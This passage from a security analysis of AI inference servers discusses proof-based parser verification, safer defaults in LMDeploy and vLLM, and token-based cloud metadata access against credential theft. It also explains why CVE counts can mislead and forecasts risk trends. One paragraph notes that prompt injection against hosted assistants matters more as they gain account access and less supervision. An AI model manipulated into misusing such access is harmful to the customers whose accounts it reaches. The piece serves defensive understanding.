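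The 123 libraries are a small share of the code that AI services use, and that code keeps changing. Verification could become a normal part of releasing a parser if developers can have an AI system update the proof whenever they change the program. If each update needs an expert, developers will probably verify only the most important components.

#### Defaults that protect inattentive operators

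Safer defaults can help operators who never read a security guide. The vulnerable versions of LMDeploy required no login for administrative functions by default, so operators had to know about the danger and act on it. vLLM, by contrast, now disables its feature for ready-made embeddings by default.

Amazon has a stricter version of its cloud metadata service that requires a program to obtain a session token before asking for credentials. An ordinary program can do this easily, but a server tricked into fetching an image link can't make the special request for the token. Sysdig considers requiring this version the most cost-effective protection against flaws like the one in LMDeploy. An operator who already required it would have kept the cloud credentials safe during those first 13 hours, and would keep them safe during the next such flaw, though an attacker could still probe other internal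 services.

Changes to default settings spread slowly because they usually reach only new installations and operators who upgrade. Developers may also hesitate to change a default if existing customers' programs depend on the old behaviour.

### Why CVE counts can rise while software gets safer

A CVE is a record of a flaw that someone has found. CVE submissions have been growing quickly, but they can grow because people are searching harder, even if software is no more dangerous than before.

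The number of published CVEs can rise while a program gets safer. For example, a program might have 20 undiscovered flaws. Its developers find and fix 20% of them each month, which is four, and their new code adds another four, so the total stays at 20. They then start using AI, which doubles the share they find to 40%. In the next month they fix eight flaws and publish eight CVEs, twice as many as before. The total falls to 16 and eventually settles at ten, and the number of CVEs returns to four a month.

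Now suppose the developers keep the same search but start writing code so quickly that they add eight flaws a month. They also end up publishing eight CVEs a month, but by then the program contains 40 flaws. The same CVE count can therefore accompany a large improvement or a serious decline.

The age of the flaws would help to distinguish these explanations. If most have been in the software for years, people are probably searching harder, but if most are in recent code, developers may be adding them faster. The address leak that returned in vLLM was in recent code. AI services are also newer than most software in the catalogue, so their CVE count has grown partly because more AI software exists.

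Counts of exploited flaws are closer to what operators care about, but they miss cases too. For example, the LMDeploy flaw was not in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws when Sysdig described the attack. The most useful figure would compare how soon attackers use a flaw with how soon operators patch it, and would have to include flaws that nobody attacked.

### When the risk would rise, level off or fall

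For organisations that run their own inference servers, the risk will rise if attackers continue to act within hours while operators take weeks to patch. It will rise further if open models reach the level of GPT-6.2 Astra before operators have narrowed the permissions of exposed programs. The risk will most likely rise in the near term, because an attacker can adopt a better model in a day, but a company that discovers that one credential opens several clusters may need months to redesign them.

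Much of the risk from a hosted assistant depends on how much authority it has. The risk could grow even as assistants get better at resisting prompt injection if vendors give them access to more accounts and let them act with less supervision. Customers who connect an assistant only to what it needs for a job would face less risk than the average customer using the same model.

The risk could level off if developers remove flaws about as fast as new features introduce them, and operators install the fixes before most attackers try to exploit the flaws. There would still be many CVEs and some serious incidents. AI that speeds up both coding and bug-finding might leave the number of flaws roughly unchanged, since in the earlier example the number stays the same whenever fixes match additions.

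The risk will fall only if successful attacks become both rarer and less rewarding. Proofs and better testing could make memory errors rare in widely used decoders, and these errors may decline before other flaws because developers can state exactly what the program must never do. Stricter metadata services and separate credentials for each cluster would limit what an attacker gains from the flaws that remain. Developers and cloud companies would have to make both changes the default for them to reach neglected servers.
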